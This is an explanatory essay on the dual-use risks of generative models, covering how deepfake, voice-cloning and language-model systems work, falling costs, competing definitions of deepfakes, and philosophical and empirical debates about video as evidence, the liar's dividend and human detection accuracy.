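# Deepfakes, fake text and AI-assisted cyberattack: the dual-use risks of generative models

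## What generative models can fabricate, and what "dual-use" means

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new images, video, sound, text or code after training on examples. People use these models to dub advertisements, draft letters and write software, but also to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, fill social media with invented supporters of a cause, and break into computers. Most of the difficulty in governing the technology arises because both groups of uses draw on the same abilities.

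Almost all of these systems use deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deep-learning model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller. The model learns what a face or a sentence looks like from patterns in the data, without anyone writing down rules.

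### How the main generators work

The face swap that gave deepfakes their name appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for putting people's faces into pornographic videos, according to *MesoNet* (2018), an early paper on detecting such forgeries. In *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, Mirsky and Lee (2020) trace the original network to a Reddit user called "deepfakes". The network has one encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, each of which turns such a list back into a picture.

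Suppose someone wants to put person A's face onto a video of person B. The software trains on many cropped pictures of both. Pictures of A pass through an encoder, E, and then a decoder, D_A, which learns to rebuild A's face. Pictures of B pass through the same encoder and then a second decoder, D_B. Training continues until D_A(E(a)) closely matches each picture a of A, and D_B(E(b)) each picture b of B. To make the swap, the software sends each frame of B's video through the encoder and then through A's decoder. The result, D_A(E(b)), shows A's face with B's expression, and the software then blends it into the original frame.

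*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) gives a heuristic explanation of why this works. The encoder processes both people's faces, so it learns what changes from frame to frame in any face, such as expression and pose. Each decoder learns the features that stay fixed in one person.

The method has to be retrained for every pair of people, a practical drawback that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. Later systems removed that requirement. SimSwap, for example, uses a face-recognition network to extract a numerical description of a person's identity from a picture, and feeds that description into a general-purpose generator. The generator can then swap in people who were not in its training data. Related programs keep the person's identity but change their movements or expressions. *Why Fake?* (2026) distinguishes reenactment, which transfers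 one person's movements and expressions to another's face, from lip-syncing, which generates mouth movements to fit a soundtrack.

Diffusion models are the newer approach to images and video. In training, the software takes a real picture and adds a little random noise, then a little more, until only noise remains. In the standard version that Li and colleagues describe, each step amounts to

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

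where x_t is the picture after t steps, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise goes in. A network learns to reverse the steps, often by predicting the noise so that the software can take it out. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again.

Captions on the training material let a user steer the process with words. OpenAI trained Sora, a video model that it withdrew in April 2026, on highly detailed captions for this reason. The *Sora System Card* (2024) adds that the model works on many frames at a time, so a person looks the same after leaving the picture and coming back. Diffusion also widened the range of possible fakes, because a face swap needs a real video to alter, whereas a text-to-video model can produce the whole scene. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues,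 2026) describes this as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of it. The model represents the speaker's identity separately from the words, much as a face swap separates identity from expression. The user can type a sentence for the model to speak in the target's voice (text-to-speech), or someone else can speak the sentence and the model changes the voice to the target's (voice conversion). Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe VoCo, an early text-based system from researchers at Adobe and Princeton that let an editor change a recording by retyping its transcript.

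A language model trains on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Repeating the prediction produces text of any length, including working code, since programs are text too. Further training on examples of helpful answers turns the model into a chatbot. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop with software tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action.

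### What they produce in late 2026, and at what price

Video has changed the most. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) puts the standard clip at 15 to 30 seconds with sound, and ranks at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, among the top three for quality. Models now also need less source material. The 2017 script needed many pictures of two people, while ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts at most nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with a written instruction, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports. It returns up to 15 seconds of video with lip-synced dialogue in several languages. Sora could already animate a single photograph in 2024.

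In February 2025, Google's Veo 2 cost 50 cents per second of footage (Jackson, *Google Veo 2's Steep Price*, 2025). By 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cost 7 cents per second (gen-ai.news, *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). At those rates, the price of a 15-second clip fell from $7.50 to about $1.05. Later that month, the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30-second high-definition videos with sound for 0.5 yuan (roughly 7 US cents) per second. That is a tenth of the price of ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5 (界面, *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元*, 2026). A still image from one of Google's cheaper models costs 3.4 cents (*Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*).

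These are list prices for models of differing quality, so they only roughly measure the fall in cost. But price is no longer much of an obstacle for someone who wants one fake clip. Google lets non-paying users try some of the new model's features (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

AI-generated voices and text were already convincing before the latest models. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another experiment, people who talked for five minutes with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. Many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, need no technical skill and can be used anonymously.

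Agents are harder to summarise because their output is a finished task. One common measure is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Bengio and colleagues put it at about two and a half hours for software work in 2025. By November 2026 the evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

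### Deepfakes, synthetic media and cheap fakes

Writers disagree about what a deepfake is, and the definition affects what a law would forbid or a detector would flag. One option is to define the word by intent. The writer Nina Schick uses "synthetic media" for anything made with deep learning and "deepfake" only for synthetic media meant to deceive. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects that this excludes the most famous examples. The makers of the Barack Obama video, the Tom Cruise clips and the alternative Christmas message from Elizabeth II did not intend to fool anyone. Habgood-Coote notes that Schick herself calls the Obama video a deepfake. Another weakness of defining deepfakes by intent is that a parody becomes a deception, with no change to the file, once somebody reposts it without the label.

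Habgood-Coote prefers to define a deepfake by how it is made, as a video that a recording technology and a deep-learning system produce together. By this definition, a deepfake may be unconvincing, accurate, or an obvious joke. A photograph also counts if the camera used deep learning to focus. Habgood-Coote accepts that this is "somewhat unintuitive" but argues that the rival definition has problems about as serious. That seems too generous to the definition by method. It does no harm in a philosophical paper that argues the technology matters less than the social norms around recordings, but a statute that used it would cover many ordinary snapshots. It also fits awkwardly with video generated from text alone, where no camera recorded the scene.

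Gazis and colleagues define a deepfake by its effect. To count, media must be plausible enough to create a credible false impression of "who did what, when, or where", and AI must have materially helped to make it. The definition does not depend on the maker's intent, and it does not count a photograph as a deepfake just because the camera used autofocus. It also covers invented events with no identifiable person in them, such as a battle that never happened.

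For problems of impersonation, consent and reputation, the most useful definition is slightly narrower. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Synthetic media is the wider class of images, video and sound made or altered by a generative model, whether deceptive or not. The Obama video is a deepfake, and so is the harmless malaria campaign in which the footballer David Beckham appears to speak several languages. The invented battle and a portrait of someone who does not exist are synthetic media but not deepfakes. Some cases are unclear. Gazis and colleagues mention a news picture in which an editor has thinned the crowd or erased a banner, which changes the impression of an event without making anyone appear to say something they did not say.

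A cheap fake is a misleading recording made by ordinary means, without machine learning. *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, by Paris and Donovan, introduced the term in 2019 for manipulation with cheap, accessible software or no software at all. Its examples include lookalikes, footage passed off as a different event, and changes of speed. The standard case is a 2019 recording of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. As MIT's *Slowing down footage* recounts, somebody slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words, and many commenters on Facebook said she looked drunk. Cheap fakes are distinguished from deepfakes by technique, not by how much damage they do, so anyone who claims that deepfakes have caused a new harm has to consider whether a slowed-down video could already have caused it.

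### What "dual-use" means

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) extend it to beneficial and harmful uses in general, and observe that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence. For example, a program that searches software for weaknesses can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

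Voice cloning shows how close the beneficial and harmful uses of a generative model can be. A patient who has lost the ability to speak can type a sentence and have a computer say it in their former voice, rebuilt from old recordings. A swindler can use the same software to imitate someone's daughter and say she is in trouble and needs money. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases of people sending money to impostors posing as a loved one. Both uses depend on a voice that relatives will recognise, so making the clone less convincing to hinder the swindler would also make it less useful to the patient.

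Companies therefore tend to restrict who may use an ability and on whom, rather than remove it. ByteDance blocks uploaded pictures of real faces when people use Seedance 2.0 through its editing app CapCut, though it is unclear whether this safeguard covers access through other firms. Google requires people to record themselves reading numbers aloud before its software will create an avatar of them, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. Google has also held back features for altering speech in existing recordings.

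Dual-use risk arises when people misuse software that works as designed, as when someone uses a cloned voice to deceive a parent. This differs from an accident, where the harm comes from a failure, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or writing faulty code. Brundage and colleagues study only cases where someone deliberately tries to undermine the security of another person or group, and leave unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety.

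Some technology is made only for harm. A nudification tool, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fabricated nude, has few benefits to weigh against the harm it does, so a government can ban it without considering what else would be lost. The image model underneath usually has many other uses, so the app can be single-purpose even though the model is dual-use. A technology's original purpose also doesn't determine whether it is dual-use. The 2017 face swap began as a script for pornography, but its successors now have uses in film and in protecting people's privacy.

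### Why media, text and hacking belong to one discussion

Video forgery, propaganda and computer intrusion used to be the concern of different specialists. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues did much to bring these subjects together. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a security firm, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They distinguished digital, physical and political security, and argued that the same properties of AI would matter in all three. AI systems are cheap to run once trained, easy to copy and quick to spread. They also put distance between an attacker and a victim. Brundage and colleagues derived three predictions from these properties about what would happen if adequate defences were not developed first.

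The first was that existing threats would expand. The example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a particular person and writes a message tailored to them, often posing as a colleague or friend. Ordinary phishing sends one crude message to thousands of people and makes money from the few who respond. Spear phishing works better, but the research and writing take skilled labour. If software does that labour, more people can carry out these attacks, including people who don't speak the victim's language. Each attacker can also carry out more of them and pursue targets that previously weren't worth the effort.

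The second prediction was that new threats would appear, because AI can do things that people cannot. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to fool that stranger's family. Speech synthesis was still noticeably imperfect in 2018, but "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" stated that there was "no obvious reason" why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. The listening experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that this forecast has largely come true.

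The third was that the typical character of attacks would change. Attackers had always had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Automation weakens that trade-off, so the paper predicted that attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. It also predicted that they would be harder to trace and would exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

The argument is more convincing about how attackers' costs would change than about total harm, because defenders can use the same tools. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that they did not resolve the eventual balance between attack and defense.

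Eight years later there is a good deal of evidence, but it is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It judged that the harms from scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. It found real cases of AI being used for political manipulation, but no widespread use. It also found criminals and state-linked groups actively using AI in cyberattacks, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

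The data have gaps because most of the evidence comes from incident databases and investigative journalism, and many victims never come forward, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Banks and other institutions also have reasons to keep quiet about fraud. The number of reported incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has risen a great deal since 2021. Some of that rise presumably reflects more abuse and some of it more attention from reporters, but the count doesn't show how much is due to each. Incident reports can establish that a kind of harm happens, but estimating how many people suffer it, or whether a countermeasure has reduced it, requires population-wide surveys, which are still few.

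## What a recording proves when it could be fake

People learn about most events from other people or from recordings. In *Seeing is not believing*, the philosopher Don Fallis describes video as often the next best thing to being there. Realistic fakes weaken that reliance on video. Fallis's main paper on the subject, *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), argues that videos now carry less information than they used to, though it doesn't claim they have become worthless.

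### Fallis's argument

Fallis argues that a video informs viewers that an event happened to the extent that it raises the probability of the event. It can do so only if such a video is more likely to turn up when the event happened than when it did not. Realistic fakes make such a video more likely to turn up when the event did not happen, so Fallis concludes that it raises the probability less than before and informs viewers less.

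The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

P(video | event) is the probability that the video turns up if the event happened, and P(video | no event) is the probability that it turns up if the event didn't happen. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event after seeing the video equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the ratio is 1, the video doesn't change the odds.

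Suppose a clip appears online that seems to show a mayor taking a bribe, and a viewer had thought there was a 1% chance that the mayor had done so. If the bribe took place, there is a 50% chance that such a clip would surface. If it did not, there is still a 0.5% chance, because someone might hire a lookalike or edit innocent footage. The clip is therefore 100 times as likely to appear if the bribe took place. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, so the viewer should now think the bribe about 50% likely. If deepfakes raise the chance of a false clip from 0.5% to 5%, the clip is only 10 times as likely to appear if the bribe took place. The odds then rise only to 10:99, and the viewer should think the bribe about 9% likely.

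Fallis takes the account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures it in bits:

information = log₂ [ P(event | video) / P(event) ]

Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit. The clip carried about 5.7 bits of information about the bribe before deepfakes and about 3.2 after.

Even in the second case, the clip makes the bribe nine times as likely as it was. The size of the loss also depends on what the viewer already believed. Someone who already thought the bribe 50% likely would go to 99% under the old ratio and only slightly less, 91%, under the new one. Fakes therefore do the most damage to videos of surprising events, when people most need evidence. More cameras would help a little by making it more likely that someone films a real bribe. But that probability cannot exceed 100%, so in this example cameras could at most double the ratio, while fakes have already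 cut it by a factor of ten.

Fallis compares deepfakes to mimicry among animals, as Keith Raymond Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. Some king snakes have no venom but have bright bands like those of venomous coral snakes. Where these king snakes are common, the bands are a less reliable sign of danger to a predator. In the same way, a genuine recording loses some of its value as evidence when deepfakes are common, even if the camera works as well as ever.

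Fallis's arithmetic is hard to dispute. Critics instead question how common convincing fakes will become, whether the lost information matters much, and whether viewers have no evidence besides the video.

### Whether the loss matters

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that this is a serious threat. They point out that animal signalling persists despite a good deal of cheating because several mechanisms keep most signals honest, and they find that the same mechanisms operate in photography.

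Signals can be honest because the sender and receiver share an interest. Nestlings beg when they are hungry, and their parents want to feed them, so neither gains from deception. Likewise, most people who share family photographs or advertise a flat want the pictures to be accurate. Physical constraints can also limit deception. A funnel-web spider signals its weight by vibrating its web, and it can do little to seem heavier. A camera's automatic workings similarly limit how much the photographer can interfere. Faking a signal can also be difficult. A peacock has to be strong to grow and carry its tail, and a doctored photograph has usually taken more skill and time than an honest one. Finally, cheats may be punished. Rhesus monkeys harass a companion who finds food and fails to call, and news organisations act against photographers who alter their pictures.

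The point about the difficulty of making deepfakes is out of date. In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and a large amount of footage. Today a 15-second clip costs about a dollar and can start from a single photograph. They allow that photographs could lose their standing as evidence if fakes became as easy to make as honest pictures, and short fake clips of a person talking are now almost as easy to make as real ones. Common interest is still a strong safeguard for family albums, but it is weak in politics and fraud, where the sender may gain by deceiving.

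Their other main argument concerns the cost of mistakes. An insect will keep visiting flowers even if many of them are fakes without pollen, provided that a wasted visit costs little and a real flower is valuable. In general, if p is the probability that a signal is honest, trusting it pays when

p × (benefit of believing a true signal) > (1 − p) × (cost of believing a false one)

Atencia-Linares and Artiga imagine a future in which fakes outnumber genuine videos but mostly show cats in funny situations. They argue that people would still do well to trust videos, even though they would form some false beliefs about cats. This seems right for video as a whole, but it is little help to someone who has to judge a particular accusation. In the bribery example, p has fallen to about 9%, so believing the clip is worthwhile only if the benefit of being right is about ten times the harm of being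 wrong, however harmless most other fakes are. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that a single deepfake could ruin a reputation or sway voters. They reply only to the claim that images in general are losing their value as evidence, and to Regina Rini's related worry that recordings will stop keeping testimony honest.

They also observe that nobody would gain by forging videos if nobody believed them, so they expect genuine and fake videos to settle into a stable mix. But videos could then be much less informative than they were in 2015. Individual forgers also have no reason to hold back to preserve public trust in video.

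### True beliefs that may not be knowledge

Fallis measures degrees of evidence. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, asks instead whether a viewer who believes a genuine video *knows* what happened.

In a well-known thought experiment, Henry is driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are just painted fronts. He points at a building and says it is a barn, and by luck he has picked the only real one. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have pointed at a fake.

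Matthews replaces the barns with medical scans. Derek, a radiologist, examines a scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. He does not know that a hacker has inserted deepfake tumours into the other scans in the batch. In a second case, Casey watches only genuine videos, but YouTube's algorithm could easily have suggested deepfakes that Casey could not have told apart from real ones.

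According to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, people know something only if their true belief owes a good deal to their own ability and they could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Derek meets the first condition but fails the second, since a different choice of scan would have led to a wrong diagnosis. Matthews then considers a batch with only one fake in it, and argues that Pritchard's theory leads to scepticism about knowledge from online videos generally. Matthews takes this as a reason to look at rival theories that might preserve such knowledge. In "Real Fakes", Harris argues that the probable existence of fakes is enough to threaten knowledge, even if there are none.

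How far this goes depends on what counts as a close possibility. Hardly anyone has a reason to forge a weather forecast, so face-swapping software does not make it a close possibility that tonight's is fake. Forgery is a closer possibility for a leaked video of a candidate in the week before an election, because more people have a reason to fake one. The argument also relies on intuitions that not everyone shares. Matthews cites several studies in which some people said that Henry does know he is looking at a barn, and suggests that realistic cases such as Derek's will produce more agreement.

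It matters whether Derek "knows", even though his diagnosis is right, because a hospital that discovered the tampering would repeat every scan in the batch, including the one he read correctly. Fakes can make people redo work or withhold trust even when nobody has been fooled, and a count of false beliefs would miss this.

### The source of a recording

Harris argues in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that the force of a video depends on who is showing it and what the audience already knows, not just on the footage, much as the force of testimony depends on the witness. The same clip is strong evidence from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks. Harris adds that this was true before deepfakes, since people could always use lookalikes or mislabel footage, and Stalin had his enemies airbrushed out of photographs.

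The bribery example shows how much the source can matter. Suppose a broadcaster speaks to the person who filmed the clip and to other witnesses, and so airs every genuine clip of the bribe but rejects nine out of ten false ones. The chance that a false clip airs is then 0.5%, and the likelihood ratio returns to 100. Viewers who see the clip on the news should think the bribe about 50% likely, and those who see it on an anonymous account about 9%. Good checks can therefore make up for a large increase in forgery, though Fallis's conclusion holds for both groups because the broadcaster's clip would have been even stronger evidence without deepfakes.

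This works only if people trust the right sources. Harris points to the conspiracy theories about the 1969 Moon landing, which spread even though widely trusted broadcasters had carried the footage. People who trust a bad source may also accept a crude fake that they would otherwise recognize. And many recordings reach people in a social media feed or over the telephone, with no source they can check. Then much depends on whether they can spot a fake by looking and listening.

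### Whether people can tell

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with recent video models. The researchers collected 271 genuine clips of one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio, and generated fake counterparts with seven video models from 2025 and 2026. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 silent five-second clips per session and could replay each one up to ten times. Half the clips were fake, but the volunteers did not know the proportion. Over 232 sessions, they recognised 76.0% of the genuine clips in the new collection but only 52.6% of the fakes. The sessions also included clips from Celeb-DF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces made with earlier methods. The volunteers caught 74.5% of those older fakes and recognised the genuine clips in that collection about as often as in the new one,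 so the difference came from the newer fakes.

Detection rates varied widely between models. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, had made by animating the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they flagged the LTX clips about as often as real footage. Each figure rests on only about a hundred judgements, so small differences between models mean little.

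Overall accuracy was about the same in a study of everyday scenes. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each. Half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and half were real footage on similar topics. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On average they predicted their own scores accurately, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their judgements were also more willing to share the videos.

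Cloned voices are harder to spot than generated faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) gave 172 people aged 18 to 30 the same detection task with 40 faces and 40 voices. Participants judged 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly. Skill with faces did not reliably predict skill with voices. Higher confidence went with somewhat higher accuracy for faces, but with slightly lower accuracy for voices.

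Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners identified the artificial ones about 60% of the time. Someone who gets a call from a supposed relative is more likely to wonder whether the caller is the right person, as in the first test, than whether the voice is synthetic.

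The best detection results are for portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that young adults correctly identified 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of pictures from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

These results also fit into Fallis's framework. A viewer's judgement that a clip looks genuine is itself evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the rate at which people accept genuine items divided by the rate at which they accept fakes. The table gives this ratio for the experiments that report the two rates separately or give enough detail to calculate them. It includes Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2025), which showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film, historical and natural scenes.

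| Experiment | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, new video models | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| Shykula and colleagues, Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Ivory and colleagues, faces | 73.6% | 42.7% | 1.7 |
| Ivory and colleagues, voices | 56.5% | 48.6% | 1.2 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 85.7% | 15.3% | 5.6 |

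Most of these ratios are low. Suppose the false clips of the mayor are all as good as the new fakes that Shykula and colleagues tested. A viewer who studies the clip and decides it looks genuine can multiply the ratio of 10 by 1.6. That raises the probability of the bribe from about 9% to about 14%, far short of the 50% the clip would have justified before deepfakes.

### Why the results differ

People's accuracy at spotting fakes varies partly because newer generators produce fakes that are harder to detect. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an experiment with images of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people caught far fewer of the fakes from more advanced models. But fakes also varied in quality before the latest models. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier video studies in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In one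 of those studies, people caught 71% of the "easy" deepfakes and 25% of the "very difficult" ones.

The method of generation also affects how often people catch a fake, but not consistently. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people caught 79% of clips made by animating a still image but only 43% of those made from text alone. Shykula and colleagues found nearly the reverse for LTX 2.3, whose animated stills were much harder to catch than its clips made from text. Sarfraz and colleagues used an earlier model from the same company, Lightricks, and had only six clips for each method. Their scenes also varied widely, while Shykula and colleagues kept to one person talking, often with little movement for a model to get wrong. Neither study shows that one method is always more deceptive.

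Accuracy also depends on what viewers are looking for. In *Synthetic Realities*, participants accepted only about 48% of the real nature footage as real. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 75.3% of clips correctly, and spotted changes in visual style more easily than alterations to a small part of the picture. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) asked 24 people whether the speaker in a video was a particular named person. They were right 80.8% of the time but accepted 26.7% of the manipulated clips.

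Laboratory conditions can make people seem better or worse at detecting fakes than they would be in everyday life. Participants usually know that some items are fake, which Ivory and colleagues think makes them more suspicious than usual. But most of the video experiments removed the sound and all of them left out the social setting, so participants could not notice that the words were out of character or that the account was a day old. Researchers also select and clean their material. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) removed breaths from both the human and the cloned recordings, and Ivory and colleagues reused these voices. This took away a possible clue, although a careful swindler might also remove the breaths.

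The proportion of fakes is the most important difference between an experiment and ordinary life. In most of these studies, half the items were fake. In 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* suggested that the actual proportion among videos might be below one in a million. It has surely risen since, but it is probably still far below half in most places where people watch videos.

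The volunteers in *DF26* caught 52.6% of fakes and wrongly rejected 24.0% of genuine clips. If half of all clips are fake, about 69% of the clips that a viewer with those rates calls fake really are. If one clip in a hundred is fake, the figure drops to about 2%. The viewer's overall accuracy still rises from about 64% to 76%, because more of the clips are genuine and the viewer judges those more accurately than fakes. A viewer who accepted every clip as genuine would be 99% accurate in the second case.

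General warnings about deepfakes are a doubtful remedy. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes that they may make people more likely to reject authentic clips without making them better at spotting fakes.

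## Recordings as a check on what people say, and the liar's dividend

Viewers who reject a genuine recording fail to learn something true, and they may also let someone get away with a lie. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep people honest about public events, and that the threat deepfakes pose to this role is greater than the risk that they will fool people.

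Rini starts with testimony, the philosophers' word for learning something because another person says it. Nobody can check most of what they hear, so people rely on speakers to be sincere and well informed. Speakers have a reason to be both, because those who are often wrong get a reputation as liars or fools. Recordings strengthen that reason, and Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop" ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge").

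### Correction and restraint

Sometimes a recording directly exposes false testimony, which Rini calls "acute correction". In 1974 US President Richard Nixon spent months denying that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides publicly repeated his denials. But his secret recording system had taped him in June 1972 ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. When he handed over the tape, even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign.

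Rini thinks a less visible effect, passive regulation, matters more. People who know that someone may be filming have a reason to be careful about what they say, even if they are not especially honest. In 2017 President Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, who said it was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey. Comey knew about the Nixon tapes and had presumably spoken knowing that a recording might surface, so the possibility of a tape made his account more credible.

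This restraint depends on two probabilities:

chance of exposure = P(someone recorded the event) × P(people believe the recording)

Suppose an official is deciding whether to lie about a public meeting, and there is a 40% chance that somebody filmed it. If everyone would believe the film, the chance of exposure is 40%. If calling the film a deepfake would work half the time, the chance falls to 20%, and an official deterred by the higher risk may now lie. This can happen even if nobody makes a deepfake, as long as the official expects the excuse to work.

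Rini suspects that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, but she offers no measurements. She also acknowledges that the effect may be limited to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home.

### Why the check has to be independent

According to Rini, a recording can settle a dispute between witnesses only if believing it does not mean trusting one more witness. She compares photographs with paintings. Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily puzzled her because it did not match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that Klenze had painted a view that is not possible from anywhere on the site. Much like a spoken report, a painting is only as reliable as the painter's skill and honesty, whereas a camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer believes. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*,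 a survey of the philosophical debate, quotes a similar point from Richard Moran. A photograph of something that happened in a park is still good evidence if the photographer never offered it as a true record, but a sentence is not good evidence if the speaker never meant it as an assertion.

Once software can produce any scene, viewers have to ask who supplied a clip and whether that person is honest, just as they would with testimony. If two people disagree about what a minister said, a clip from one of them is then no better evidence than that person's word.

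Rini expects the change to come through "backstop crises", which are public disputes over whether a damaging recording is genuine. She imagines a tape, released late in an election campaign, on which a candidate seems to collude with foreign intelligence officers. The candidate says the tape is fake. Even people who think the candidate capable of collusion would have grounds for doubt, because so many others would have a motive to forge it. After a few such crises, people would begin to doubt every recording. This is a stronger claim than Fallis's, since he argues that a video loses only some of its information.

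### Habgood-Coote's replies

Habgood-Coote denies that recordings were ever independent in this way. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Viewers of a recording likewise rely on camera makers, editors and broadcasters to follow rules, and on others to enforce them. Following the philosopher Dominic Lopes, Habgood-Coote argues that Photoshop did not ruin news photography because altering news pictures is unprofessional and news organisations punish it. On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks the same rules as a misleading edit or a false caption, and makes recordings somewhat less reliable without turning them into a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs an outside check, since people can compare witnesses' accounts.

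Fakery is also much older than deep learning. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors to represent atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards and sold the pictures labelled with dates and names. Film-makers covering the Spanish–American War of 1898 staged cavalry charges and used toy boats for naval battles. Habgood-Coote argues that if widespread fakery were enough to stop people from learning things from recordings, they could never have learned much from them.

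The remedy at that time was a change in professional norms. In the 1880s American journalists commonly invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s they had made accuracy part of their professional identity, and the word had become an insult. News photographers later used it against colleagues who altered pictures.

Habgood-Coote concludes that people who look mainly to detection software have mistaken a social problem for a technical one. Other measures might be cheaper and more effective, such as making "deepfake" a term of criticism, removing the profit from deepfake pornography and banning the forums where people share it. One precedent is #YourSlipIsShowing, a hashtag that two Black women started in 2014 and that Twitter users attached to accounts whose owners falsely claimed to be Black. Shaming of this kind probably works better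 on newspapers, where a photographer known for faking can lose a career, than on anonymous posters, who lose only a throwaway account.

### What Rini can answer

Rini anticipated the argument from history, and her best reply is that still photographs have had video to back them up. In 2019 a picture circulated in which Joe Biden seemed to be nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, and a journalist looked for video to find out what had happened. People may have kept some trust in photographs after Photoshop because they could check them against video, and deepfakes weaken that check.

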